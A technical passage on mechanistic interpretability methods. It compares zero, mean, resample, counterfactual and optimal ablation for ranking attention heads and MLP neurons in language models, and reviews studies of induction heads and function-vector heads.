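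Apart from sampling error, mean ablation can overstate a component's optimal damage but can't understate it. If mean ablation of a head does almost nothing, an uninformative constant serves the model almost as well as the head's real output, and optimal ablation would find the head at least as dispensable. Large damage under mean ablation is less conclusive, as it may partly reflect spoofing. A researcher can therefore find the top ten components by optimal damage without optimising a constant for every component. The researcher mean-ablates each component, ranks them by damage, and optimises constants from the top of the list downwards. The search can stop when the next component's mean damage is below the tenth-highest optimal damage found so far, because no component further down can belong in the top ten.

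### The methods compared in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson applied six methods to 156 components of GPT-2 small (144 attention heads and 12 whole MLP layers) on the two-name task. They did not ablate individual neurons. Their loss is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, so damage cannot be negative.

| Replacement | Average damage | Optimal damage as a share of this damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
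|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the best constant causes a third as much damage as mean ablation and a ninth as much as zeroing. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra damage to spoofing, since the best constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do. If they are right, most of the damage measured when researchers zero, mean-ablate or resample a typical component in this task comes from the replacement itself.

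The last column compares rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the components in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Mean and resample ablation are equally close to the counterfactual ranking, though resampling does more damage. The shares of 33.0% and 17.7% differ by a factor of 1.9, close to the factor of two in the linear example. Zero ablation is the outlier, as expected if the components' constant parts differ a lot in size.

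Optimal and counterfactual damage are nearly equal for the median component, but the average counterfactual damage is more than eight times the average optimal damage. A small number of components must therefore account for most of the difference. These are probably near the top of the ranking, where the choice of method matters most.

Counterfactual ablation is a reasonable but imperfect standard of comparison, because replacing one pair of names with another inserts false information as well as deleting the correct information. Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is the better measure. If so, a higher correlation with the counterfactual ranking can only be supporting evidence.

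The choice matters more when a researcher replaces most of the network at once, as in a test of whether a circuit is sufficient. The same paper reports a search for the best circuit of 1,000 connections under each method, with everything outside the circuit replaced. The loss with optimal constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampled values. The method also affected how the hand-built circuit of Wang and colleagues compared with other circuits. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower, while with the other replacements, smaller circuits had losses 84% to 85% lower.

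Optimal ablation has limitations, some of which Li and Janson acknowledge. If every value a component can take conveys specific information about the input, no constant is neutral and some spoofing remains. The optimised constants may also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. That assumption is harder to justify for induction, which many models perform with several heads.

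### Later comparisons of zero and mean ablation

Three later experiments compared zeroing with mean ablation in newer models, with results that at first seem hard to reconcile.

The first was an informal experiment from 2026 on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into thousands of *features*, few of them active at once. One feature in layer 12 responded to repeated tokens. Zeroing a single head in that layer reduced the feature by 57%, but mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%, so the apparent link between the head and this induction feature depended on the ablation method. Three other heads in the layer also gave different results under the two methods. However, ablating the head whose removal most harmed accuracy on the induction task reduced a different feature by about 30% under both methods.

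This experiment covered one layer of one model and measured the strength of a feature, not a task loss. The difference matters if the percentages are averages over prompts, as they seem to be. If the feature were a linear function of the head's output, mean ablation could not change the feature's average over the reference prompts, however much the head made it vary between prompts. An average activation is therefore a poor test of what mean ablation removes. A loss doesn't have this problem. In the earlier example, mean-ablating head B leaves the average prediction at 0 but raises the loss by 1. The experiment does show that much of the 57% came from the head's constant part, but it gives little reason to think that the varying part was irrelevant.

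Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found much closer agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They removed the five heads that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Replacement | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
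| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

On both mathematics tests, zero and mean ablation differ by less than five points, which is small compared with the drops they cause. Most of the harm must therefore come from losing the varying part of these heads' output, rather than from the choice of zero as the replacement. But Bair and colleagues selected the five heads by zeroing and did not repeat the search with mean ablation. They also set aside a few heads in the early layers whose removal damaged many abilities at once. One of these attends overwhelmingly to the first token, which suggests a nearly constant output, and such heads are the most likely to rank differently under the two methods. The table therefore shows that the five selected heads matter under both methods, but it does not establish that the two rankings agree.

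Park and colleagues tried both mean ablation and zeroing, and chose zeroing. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, they mean-ablated two sets of five heads, one associated with reasoning and one with the original base model. Accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from about 60% to about 50% in both cases, which they thought separated the groups too weakly. Their stronger reason for choosing zeroing was that open-ended mathematical prompts vary so much in length, content and stage of reasoning that it is hard to construct a suitable reference distribution.

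The two sets may matter about equally, so the weak separation does not count against mean ablation. Choosing a method because it produces a difference also risks selecting for artefacts. In the paper's main results, zeroing one group reduced accuracy on the same problems from 66.2% to 59.0%, and zeroing the other reduced it to 53.0%. If the test has 83 questions, as the scores suggest, those two results differ by five questions. Zeroing a third group, associated with trivia questions, reduced the scores on all four tests to zero. Without a mean-ablation result for that group, nobody can tell whether the model lost information or only a constant it needs to function. Park and colleagues are suitably cautious, and treat a large drop only as evidence that switching the heads off completely removes something the model needs.

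None of these experiments ranked every head in a model by both methods, so the full comparison in GPT-2 small is still the best evidence on rankings, even though that model dates from 2019.

### When each method is appropriate

Zero ablation needs no reference data, and it shows what happens when someone removes a component and changes nothing else. It is hard to avoid when the model generates long texts that have no common structure. It would also measure deletion well in a network trained with the same components randomly switched off, because later layers would have learned to treat a zero as a missing component. Li and Janson point out that such training encourages a network to spread each computation over many components, which makes computations harder to localise.

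Mean ablation is the most practical choice for ranking all of a model's components. Apart from the test runs, it requires only one pass over the reference data, and it adds no randomness of its own. These are considerable advantages when ranking tens of thousands of neurons whose individual effects are small.

With resampling, every replacement is a value the component really produces. Mean ablation tends to shrink the residual stream, because an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than a typical one, and layer normalisation then enlarges everything else in the stream. Resampling avoids most of this, but the content of each draw is misleading, and the results are noisy unless averaged over many draws.

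Counterfactual ablation tests for a specific piece of information, so it is the most precise method but also the easiest to misread. In the sequence "river seven coat lamp river", one counterfactual changes "seven" to "nine". The induction head then copies the wrong word, so its damage is large. The previous-token head, at the position after the first "river", still records "river", so its damage is close to zero. Another counterfactual changes the first "river" to "piano". The previous-token head then records the wrong word and the match fails, so its damage is large too. A ranking based only on the first edit would miss the previous-token head, which is half of the circuit.

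Edited prompts also need to line up with the originals token by token. Li and Janson give examples where this fails, such as adding "not" to a sentence, which shifts every later word by one position.

Optimal ablation is best suited to claims about the size of an effect, or to confirming the top-ranked components from a method that needs less compute. Each constant for a head in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers, so the search is manageable for a few dozen heads. For a neuron, the constant is a single number, and trying a range of values may be enough.

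### Which inputs to average over

A mean keeps whatever the reference inputs have in common. For induction, the obvious reference is the test set itself, which consists of random sequences that repeat after, say, 50 tokens. Averaging an induction head's output over many of these sequences removes the identity of the tokens, so the head can no longer indicate which token comes next. But the mean can still contain other information that is useful for the task.

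When every reference sequence contains repeated text, a component whose output indicates the repetition throughout the second copy will have much the same output in each sequence. Replacing that output with its mean preserves the signal, so the component appears unimportant even if the model would stop copying without it.

Fixed positions can also hide a head's importance. Some induction circuits in GPT-2 seem to rely on an earlier head that finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. If every sequence repeats after exactly 50 tokens, the position passed on at token 60 is always 10. An average taken separately at token 60 also encodes position 10, so the induction head can still attend to position 11. Mean ablation would then show little or no damage for a head that the circuit depends on. Varying the distance between the copies from prompt to prompt solves this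 problem, as does averaging over sequences that don't repeat.

For induction, the corrupted prompts are random sequences of the same length without any repetition. The mean activation over these prompts contains no information about repetition, so ablating with it removes the general signal along with the details. In the two-name task, computing the mean over corrupted prompts instead of task prompts made little difference, with rank correlations of 0.825 and 0.833. The choice could matter more for induction, because the task consists entirely of repetition.

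A third option is to compute the mean over ordinary text. Average activations on random tokens probably differ from those on English sentences, and using an English mean introduces that difference on every test prompt. Some of the damage may then have nothing to do with induction. But a researcher can use the same means for every task, so differences in damage between tasks can't be due to different replacement values.

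Computing damages with both repeated and unrepeated references is a check that takes little compute. A component whose damage is large only with the unrepeated reference probably contributes something common to all repeated sequences, such as a signal that the sequence is repeating.

### Positions, the first token and held-out prompts

The researcher must also choose between a separate mean for each token position and a single mean for all positions. Positional means preserve more of the model's normal state, because many activations depend on position. They work best when the same position has the same role in every prompt, and help less in the single-pair design, where A and B can appear anywhere.

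When prompts differ in length, the mean at the last positions may come from very few of them. If only one reference prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and replacing it changes nothing. Li and Janson, who averaged over 20,000 samples, therefore pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. Resampling has a similar problem, so they padded the start of the replacement prompt when it was too short. The results also depend on how well the prompts align. Resampling did relatively little harm on a task whose prompts all follow one template, and much more on the two-name task, where templates differ at nearly every word.

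For its circuits, the same paper used one optimised constant at all positions. It computed the constant's starting value without the first ten positions, because early positions can behave unusually. The single constant still gave lower losses than positional versions of the other methods, although the proof doesn't guarantee this.

Another study found that the type of mean can have a large effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, whose main subject is how much circuits change when the data do, varied the settings of a search method in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's:

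| Task | Error with one overall mean | Error with positional means |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Two names | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war began in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The error more than doubled after the switch to positional means, and much of the circuit changed. The sizes and overlaps that Méloux and colleagues report imply that the two circuits had 28 and 33 connections and shared only 14. The cause is unclear, and it is surprising that the largest change came in a task with such uniform prompts. The search also scored connections between components rather than the components themselves, and it estimated their effects from gradients. The result is a good reason to report which mean was used, but it does not show that positional means give a worse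 ranking of heads when a researcher measures the damage directly.

The first token often needs separate treatment. Many researchers begin every prompt with the same start-of-text token. It can attend only to itself, so its activations are identical in every prompt and carry no information about the input. Heads often attend to it when the text contains nothing relevant to their function. Replacing its activations with zero or with an average over other positions could therefore disrupt many later heads without removing any information about the input, so Li and Janson do not ablate it. A mean taken separately at each position leaves the first token's activations unchanged. A single mean over all positions should be computed without the first token and should not be applied to it.

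The reference prompts should be separate from the test prompts. If a test prompt is one of the $n$ prompts in the average, the replacement keeps $1/n$ of that prompt's deviation from the mean of the others. This is 2% with 50 prompts and negligible with 20,000. Separation matters more for optimised constants, because gradient descent can fit them to peculiarities of the sample. In an experiment on factual recall, Li and Janson fitted them on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the other 40%.

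### Where to overwrite the value

A head's output can be replaced either as $r_i$, the weighted average of its value vectors, which has 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small, or as $W_O r_i$, the vector that the head adds to the 768-dimensional residual stream. Because multiplication by $W_O$ is linear, zero, mean and resample ablation give the same result at either point, as long as the layer's bias stays in place. Optimal ablation does not, because a constant chosen in the full stream could point in directions to which the head can never write, and might lower the loss by doing so. Li and Janson therefore optimise the 64-dimensional vector, which also cuts the number of parameters by a factor of 12.

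Overwriting the attention pattern is a different experiment. The head keeps reading the real tokens, and only its choice of where to look is fixed. On sequences that all repeat after 50 tokens, an ideal induction head has the same pattern in every prompt, always attending 49 positions back. The average pattern is therefore the correct one, and replacing the pattern with its mean does no damage, whereas replacing the output with *its* mean destroys the head's contribution. (Freezing the patterns of later heads serves another purpose, which is to stop them from adjusting to an ablation.)

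Zeroing also has different effects at different stages of the attention computation. Setting the attention weights to zero removes the head's output, apart from biases. Setting the scores to zero before the softmax makes the head attend equally to every position so far, and its output becomes an average over the prompt's tokens. This isn't a total ablation, because that average still depends on the input.

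For an MLP neuron, the corresponding choice is whether to replace the value before or after the nonlinear function. Suppose the function's input is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and the function sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Replacing the input with its mean of 0 gives an activation of 0, but the mean activation is 0.5. Mean ablation of the activation $a_n$ therefore uses 0.5. If a neuron's activations cluster around one value, that value may be a better replacement than the mean.

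## Scoring and ranking attention heads

Given a task loss and a replacement value for every head, a short program produces the ranking:

```
means = average output of each head over the reference prompts
clean = intact model's task loss on each test sequence

for each layer l and head h:
    for each test sequence s:
        run the model on s with the output of head (l, h) set to means[l, h]
        damage[l, h, s] = task loss on s - clean[s]
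    score[l, h] = average of damage[l, h, s] over all s

sort the heads by score, largest first
```

Subtracting the intact model's loss on the same sequence removes the large differences in difficulty between sequences. Storing the damage for each sequence, not only the average, takes little memory and lets the researcher later compute standard errors and find heads that matter on only a few prompts.

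For GPT-2 small, the ranking takes 144 ablated runs over the test set, one for each head, plus one intact run and one run to collect the means. With 500 sequences of 100 tokens, the ablated runs cover 7.2 million tokens, which a modern GPU should process in minutes. The layers before the ablated head's layer compute the same results as in the intact run, so the program can store those results and start each ablated run from the head's own layer. On average, this leaves 6.5 of the 12 layers to run.

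Ranking heads takes much more compute in larger models. Olsson and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as $N^{1.33}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, assuming that the number of heads grows as $N^{0.33}$. Their own models suggest a steeper increase, since the one with 13 million parameters has 32 heads and the one with 2.7 billion has 1,152. Across that range, the number of heads grew roughly as $N^{0.67}$, so the compute grew roughly as $N^{1.67}$. A model with 7 billion parameters and 1,024 heads needs about 400 times as much compute as GPT-2 small for the same test set. This may be one reason researchers who study large models often remove preselected groups of heads instead of testing each one.

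### Signed and absolute damage

The program above sorts by signed damage, which identifies the heads that the model needs to do well. Sorting by absolute damage would identify the heads that affect the task in either direction, so a head whose removal lowers the loss by 0.5 nats would rank above one whose removal raises it by 0.1.

To rank heads by absolute damage, the researcher should average the damage over sequences before taking the absolute value. Otherwise, a head whose ablation raises the loss by 1 nat on half the sequences and lowers it by 1 nat on the other half gets a score of 1 instead of 0. Noise also inflates absolute values. If the standard error is 0.05 nats, a head with no effect will have an absolute damage of about 0.04 nats on average.

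The sign can also depend on the outcome measure. In small models without MLP layers, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads increased their measure of in-context learning, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Suppose that removing a head adds 0.3 nats at token 50 and 0.2 nats at token 500. The model is worse at both positions, but the difference grows by 0.1 nats, so in-context learning appears to have improved. They suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from ordinary language statistics or from the context, so an ablation that damages the model's use of those statistics leaves more for the context to contribute.

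### Removing the top heads together

To find out what the top heads contribute as a group, a researcher can remove the first $k$ of them at once and plot the damage against $k$:

$$D(k) = L(\text{top } k \text{ heads ablated}) - L(\text{intact model}).$$

$D(1)$ is the damage from removing the top head, but $D(2)$ need not equal the sum of the top two heads' individual damages, because heads that share work can each look dispensable when removed alone. Computing the curve takes at most one more run over the test set per head. A more thorough method is to measure all the remaining heads again after every removal and then remove the one that now matters most. For GPT-2 small this takes $144 + 143 + \dots + 1 = 10{,}440$ runs.

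Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, plotted such curves for 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to complete abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B, written with words or symbols instead of letters. One of the rankings used *patching*, which inserts a head's average output from intact prompts into a corrupted prompt and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises. They then zeroed the heads cumulatively in that order. In Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, zeroing 125 heads lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing, and zeroing 800 lowered it to zero. Zero is far below guessing, so by then the model had probably stopped giving any of the four options and the curve no longer measured pattern completion.

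Removing enough heads in any order will destroy the task, so a ranking needs to be compared with random removal. Across the 17 models, the extra accuracy lost by removing heads in the patching order rather than at random peaked at 42.6 percentage points, with 12.5% of heads removed. The gap must eventually shrink, because accuracy reaches its floor in both cases.

A sorted list does not show where the important heads end. Suppose that in GPT-2 small ten heads each have a damage of 0.1 nats and the other 134 have a damage of 0.01 each. There is a clear gap after the tenth head, but the damages of the other 134 add up to 1.34 nats, more than the top ten's total of 1.0. Finding out whether those 134 heads matter as a group requires removing them together. In real models, the damages may also decline smoothly, with no gap.

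Researchers therefore often choose a fixed percentage. The top 2% is about 3 heads in GPT-2 small and 20 in a model with 1,024 heads, and there is no particular reason to choose either number. It is easier to defend a cut-off based on the curve, such as the smallest $k$ for which $D(k)$ reaches 90% of the intact model's margin over the uninformed loss. This cut-off still depends on the choice of 90% and the order of removal, so the whole curve is worth publishing.

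### Ranking by damage and ranking by score

Many papers that appear to rank heads by ablation instead rank them by an observed score, such as the induction score, and then ablate the top few per cent together. This tests whether the selected group matters, but it doesn't measure the damage from ablating each head individually, and it can't reveal an important head that the score missed.

Induction scores take less compute than damage measurements, because one set of intact runs gives the scores of all the heads in a model, while measuring damage takes a separate ablated run for each head. Unlike damage, the score also describes what a head does.

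A head can have a high induction score but cause little damage when ablated, because another head does the same job or because the head attends to the right token without copying it. A head may even do the opposite of copying. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers that attended like induction heads but scored negatively on copying. Removing such a head could improve performance on the induction task.

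The reverse also happens, as with the previous-token head. Removing a head that keeps the whole model working properly will also cause high damage on almost any task. In one six-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that was not an induction head, but removing it changed the model's predictions much as if induction heads had never formed. They could not explain what the head did.

Pinier and colleagues' main score is an extreme example of a poor guide to a head's importance. It measured how closely a head's outputs resembled human brain activity recorded during the same task, and its rank correlation with the patching effect averaged 0.017 across the 17 models. Removing heads in the order of this score did more harm than random removal in most models, but the extra loss peaked at only 12.8 points. Another score measured how closely a head's attention matched a pattern that favours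 the symbol appearing only once. Removing the heads that ranked highest on it generally did less harm than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was still 63.5% after 800 of them were removed, while the median for random removal had fallen below 50%. Random removal takes out some of the heads that the task relies on, which this score evidently did not rank highly.

### Removing induction heads

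The main evidence on induction heads comes from four studies. Only the first, by Olsson and colleagues, ablated heads one at a time. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, studied larger models and *few-shot* tasks, in which the prompt gives several solved examples before a new question. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with a second type of head. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated that comparison in models with unusual architectures.

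| Study | Models | Heads removed | Replacement | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Small models of 1 to 6 layers | Every head, one at a time | Zero, with attention patterns frozen | The other heads |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Llama-3-8B, InternLM2-20B | Top 1% and 3% by induction score | Mean | Random heads from the same layers |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 12 models, 70 million to 7 billion parameters | Top 1% to 20% by each score | Mean | Random heads |
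| Kapl and colleagues | Three main models, up to 3 billion parameters | Top 1% to 20% by each score | Mean | Random heads |

All four tested whether induction heads matter for in-context learning in general. None measured damage on the induction task, so their results can't be read as rankings for that task.

The frozen attention patterns in the first study affect which heads look important. Olsson and colleagues saved all the attention patterns from one run of each model, then ran it again with one head zeroed and the others forced to use the saved patterns. A previous-token head contributes to induction mainly by directing the induction head's attention. With the patterns frozen, the induction head still attends to the right place after the previous-token head is zeroed, so this method should assign the previous-token head a low damage score even though induction depends on it.

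Freezing the attention patterns is useful in models without MLP layers because the logits are then a sum of contributions from the heads and the current token's embedding, apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation. Zeroing a head therefore subtracts its terms and changes little else. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning, as they measured it, in these models.

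"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports ablations on small models with MLP layers. It presents the results as strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in these models, but weaker evidence that they account for most of it. One concern was that removing a head might shift the inputs of some neurons and disrupt them even if the head had no meaningful role. This is a known weakness of zeroing, and mean ablation would probably reduce it. Another concern was that a mechanism in an MLP layer might rely on two heads but work reasonably well with only one of them. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads also had the opposite effect on the in-context score from removing the others. The full-scale models were not ablated, so the evidence for them was only correlational. Induction heads appeared during the same early phase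 of training in which in-context learning improved sharply, but other mechanisms could have formed in that phase too.

Crosbie and Shutova supplied causal evidence for larger models. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by induction score and replaced the top ones with their average activations on 500 long samples of ordinary English. In one task, the model saw ten short letter sequences labelled "Foo" if they alternated between two letters (such as X H X H) and "Bar" if they did not, and then had to label a new one. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

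| Model | Heads removed | Intact | Top heads by score removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1% (about 10) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% (about 31) | 91.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1% (about 23) | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 |
| InternLM2-20B | 3% (about 69) | 88.1 | 72.5 | 84.1 |

Guessing gives 50%, so removing about 31 heads left Llama with almost no ability to do the task. Removing random heads from the same layers did far less damage. The effect also appeared in some ordinary language tasks. On a test of whether sentences are subjective, removing the top 1% of heads eliminated 63.8% of the benefit Llama got from ten examples, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

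The InternLM2 results also show why a cut-off has to be specific to a task. Ablating the top 3% of heads instead of the top 1% lowered performance on the letter sequences by only 0.9 points. On a task of sorting word pairs into four categories, ablating the same additional heads reduced accuracy from 67.9% to 41.3%. The first task alone would have suggested that the important heads were all in the top 1%.

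Crosbie and Shutova then tried to show that the heads matter because they perform induction. They kept the heads but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. In Llama, this did nearly as much harm as removing the heads. Accuracy on the letter sequences fell to 65.3% when they blocked this attention in the top 1% of heads. In InternLM2, blocking usually did more harm than removal. For the top 3% of heads, accuracy was 61.2% with blocking and 72.5% with removal.

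Blocking may do more harm than removal because attention weights must sum to one. A head that can't attend to the right token attends to others instead, and its output may disrupt later layers in a way a constant would not. For the letter tasks, the blocking covered only labels, line breaks and colons, so it would affect any head that takes information from the examples' labels. The experiment shows that these heads rely on such attention, but it can't establish that they use it to copy labels.

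### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt proposed a different explanation for such results, based on *function-vector heads* (FV heads). An FV head's output compactly represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. If the examples pair words with their opposites, the output represents something like "give the opposite". Adding such outputs to a prompt with no useful examples can make the model do the task.

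Measuring the FV score of a head takes three steps:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts that demonstrate the same task, $t$. Call this average $\bar a^t$.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt $\tilde x$ with $\bar a^t$ and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

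$$S_{\mathrm{FV}} = p(y \mid \tilde x,\ a := \bar a^t) - p(y \mid \tilde x).$$

This uses the same operation as mean ablation, but to preserve task information, which the average retains because the prompts share a task. Removing an FV head's contribution therefore requires averaging over many different tasks, because an average over prompts for one task would restore that information.

Few heads rank near the top on both induction score and FV score. Yin and Steinhardt found no overlap between the top 2% of heads on each score in seven of the twelve models, and an overlap of 5% to 15% in the rest. This measure is coarse in small models, where 2% is one to three heads. The scores are still related, since in most models the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Many of them had been strong induction heads earlier in training.

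Because of this relation, a group of heads selected by induction score probably includes some that also act as FV heads. To limit this overlap, Yin and Steinhardt skipped the top 2% of heads by FV score when removing induction heads, and the top 2% by induction score when removing FV heads. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. With exclusion, removing induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters, while removing FV heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the two types widened with model size, and in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, they mattered about equally. The main result held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced a head's output with zeros, or with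 the output of a different head chosen at random, instead of the mean. They concluded that earlier studies had attributed to induction heads effects that came from heads that act as both types.

This is a plausible explanation of Crosbie and Shutova's results but not a direct test of them, because the models were different and the 19 tasks did not include their letter patterns. Their meaningless labels may also make copying more useful than it is in natural tasks. The exclusion experiment also doesn't measure the full importance of induction. If a head both copies tokens and represents the task, excluding it from the ablation leaves its copying intact, so the experiment measures only what the remaining induction heads add.

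The comparison also favours FV heads because their score measures, by intervention, whether a head raises the probability of the right answer in few-shot prompts, which is very close to the outcome being tested. The induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for scoring and testing, so the result isn't circular, but a score based on effects should generally find heads that matter more than those found by a score based on attention. A fairer comparison would select induction heads by their measured effect on copying.

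### Few-shot accuracy and token loss

Induction heads ranked below FV heads on few-shot accuracy, but the order reversed when Yin and Steinhardt removed the same heads in the same way and measured a different outcome. Like Olsson and colleagues, they measured how much lower the loss on ordinary text was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this difference more than removing FV heads did, although the contrast was weaker in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt see the choice of outcome as the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier work.

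In their smallest models, neither type of head affected the token-loss difference much more than random heads did. This is hard to reconcile with the large effects that Olsson and colleagues found in small models. Possible partial explanations are exclusion, the frozen attention patterns, and the fact that Olsson and colleagues trained their own models, some without MLP layers.

Kapl and colleagues repeated the exclusion experiment in three models that each apply 36 layers to their input. The first was an ordinary transformer. The second, a *grown* model, began training with four layers and repeatedly duplicated a block of four until it had 36. The third, a *looped* model, applied one block of eight layers twice in every run. All three make 576 head computations per run, but the looped model has only 448 distinct heads because those in the repeated block run twice. They ranked and ablated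 each use of a repeated head separately, which makes sense because the same head can have different effects at different depths.

In all three models, removing FV heads harmed few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse held for the token-loss difference. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger fractions of the induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve heads with the highest induction scores descended from two heads in the original four layers. Each model was trained only once, so some of the contrast between architectures could be due to chance.

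They also plotted the rise in loss at each position after removing 9% of the heads, which reveals a problem with the token-loss difference. Removing FV heads raised the loss early in the text, and the effect then levelled off, while removing induction heads did more harm the further the text went on. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually did more harm than removing FV heads. In the ordinary model it never did, so FV heads mattered more for predicting late tokens even though induction heads mattered more for the *difference* in loss between early and late tokens.

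Suppose that removing FV heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at both token 50 and token 500, while removing induction heads raises it by 0.05 nats at token 50 and 0.20 nats at token 500. Removing the FV heads does more damage at both positions, but it doesn't change the difference between the two losses (token 50 minus token 500). Removing the induction heads reduces that difference by 0.15 nats. The change in the difference measures how much a head helps the model benefit from a longer context, and excludes help that is equal at both positions. The loss at token 500 reflects both kinds of help, so it is the better measure for ranking heads by their effect on late-token prediction, while the difference is better suited to questions about longer context.

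Kapl and colleagues also used different interventions for their few-shot and token-loss results. For token loss, they replaced each selected head's output at every position, using averages from ordinary text. For few-shot tasks, they replaced it only at the last prompt position and while the model generated the answer, using averages over 29 tasks. A head that processes the examples earlier in the prompt could therefore still work normally there in the few-shot test. This restriction suits FV heads, whose score is also measured at the last position, and may make induction heads look less important for few-shot performance than they are. Running both tests with replacement at every position would show how much of the difference between the results remains.

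## Scoring and ranking MLP neurons

The program for ranking heads also works for neurons, except that it overwrites a single number, $a_n$, at each position instead of a vector. But GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, 256 for every head, so ablating each one on 500 sequences of 100 tokens means running 1.8 billion tokens through the model, compared with 7.2 million for the heads. The effects are also much smaller. If the context improves a model's induction loss by 8.7 nats, an equal share of that improvement would be 0.0002 nats per neuron, compared with 0.06 per head. Real contributions are uneven, but ablating most neurons will do almost no damage. For induction this may be true of nearly all of them, since models with no MLP layers can do the task.

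### Estimating damage from the gradient

Researchers therefore often estimate the damage instead of measuring it. For a small change in an activation, the change in the loss is roughly that change times the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to the activation. Let $L_s$ be the task loss on sequence $s$ and $a_{n,i}$ the activation of neuron $n$ at position $i$. Mean ablation changes this activation by $\bar a_n - a_{n,i}$, so the estimated damage is

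$$\hat\Delta_n(s) = \sum_i (\bar a_n - a_{n,i})\, \frac{\partial L_s}{\partial a_{n,i}},$$

which the researcher then averages over sequences. This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the damage around the intact model. The sum covers all positions, not only the scored ones, because a neuron's output at one position can affect later predictions through attention.

Since the neuron writes along one fixed vector $v_n$, the chain rule gives

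$$\frac{\partial L_s}{\partial a_{n,i}} = v_n \cdot g_{s,i},$$

where $g_{s,i}$ is the gradient with respect to the residual stream just after the neuron's layer. A single backward pass, the same computation that training uses, produces $g_{s,i}$ for every layer and position. A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward one, so estimates for all 36,864 neurons need about as much compute as running the test set three times.

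Suppose a neuron has a mean activation of 0.1, but at one position its activation is 2.1 and the loss gradient is −0.05 nats per unit of activation. That position adds $(0.1 - 2.1) \times (-0.05) = 0.1$ nats to the estimate. If the reference prompts are also the test prompts, and all positions use the same mean, the average estimate equals minus the covariance of the activation and the gradient, multiplied by the number of positions. A neuron therefore scores highly if it is active where more activation lowers the loss. A neuron with a large but constant output scores zero, which is correct because mean ablation doesn't change its output.

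*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this estimate to models with up to 2.5 million neurons. It replaces the mean with each neuron's activation on an edited prompt, and the loss with a logit difference.

### When the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the actual activation to the mean. This assumption fails badly for cross-entropy when the model is confident. If the correct token has a probability of 0.999, the slope of the loss with respect to its logit is −0.001. For a neuron that adds 5 to that logit, the estimated damage is 0.005 nats, but the true damage is 0.138. At a probability of 0.5, the estimate is 2.5 nats and the true damage is 4.3, a much smaller proportional error. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the estimate is never too high if a neuron acts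 on the logits directly and linearly. Using logit difference as the metric avoids most of this problem.

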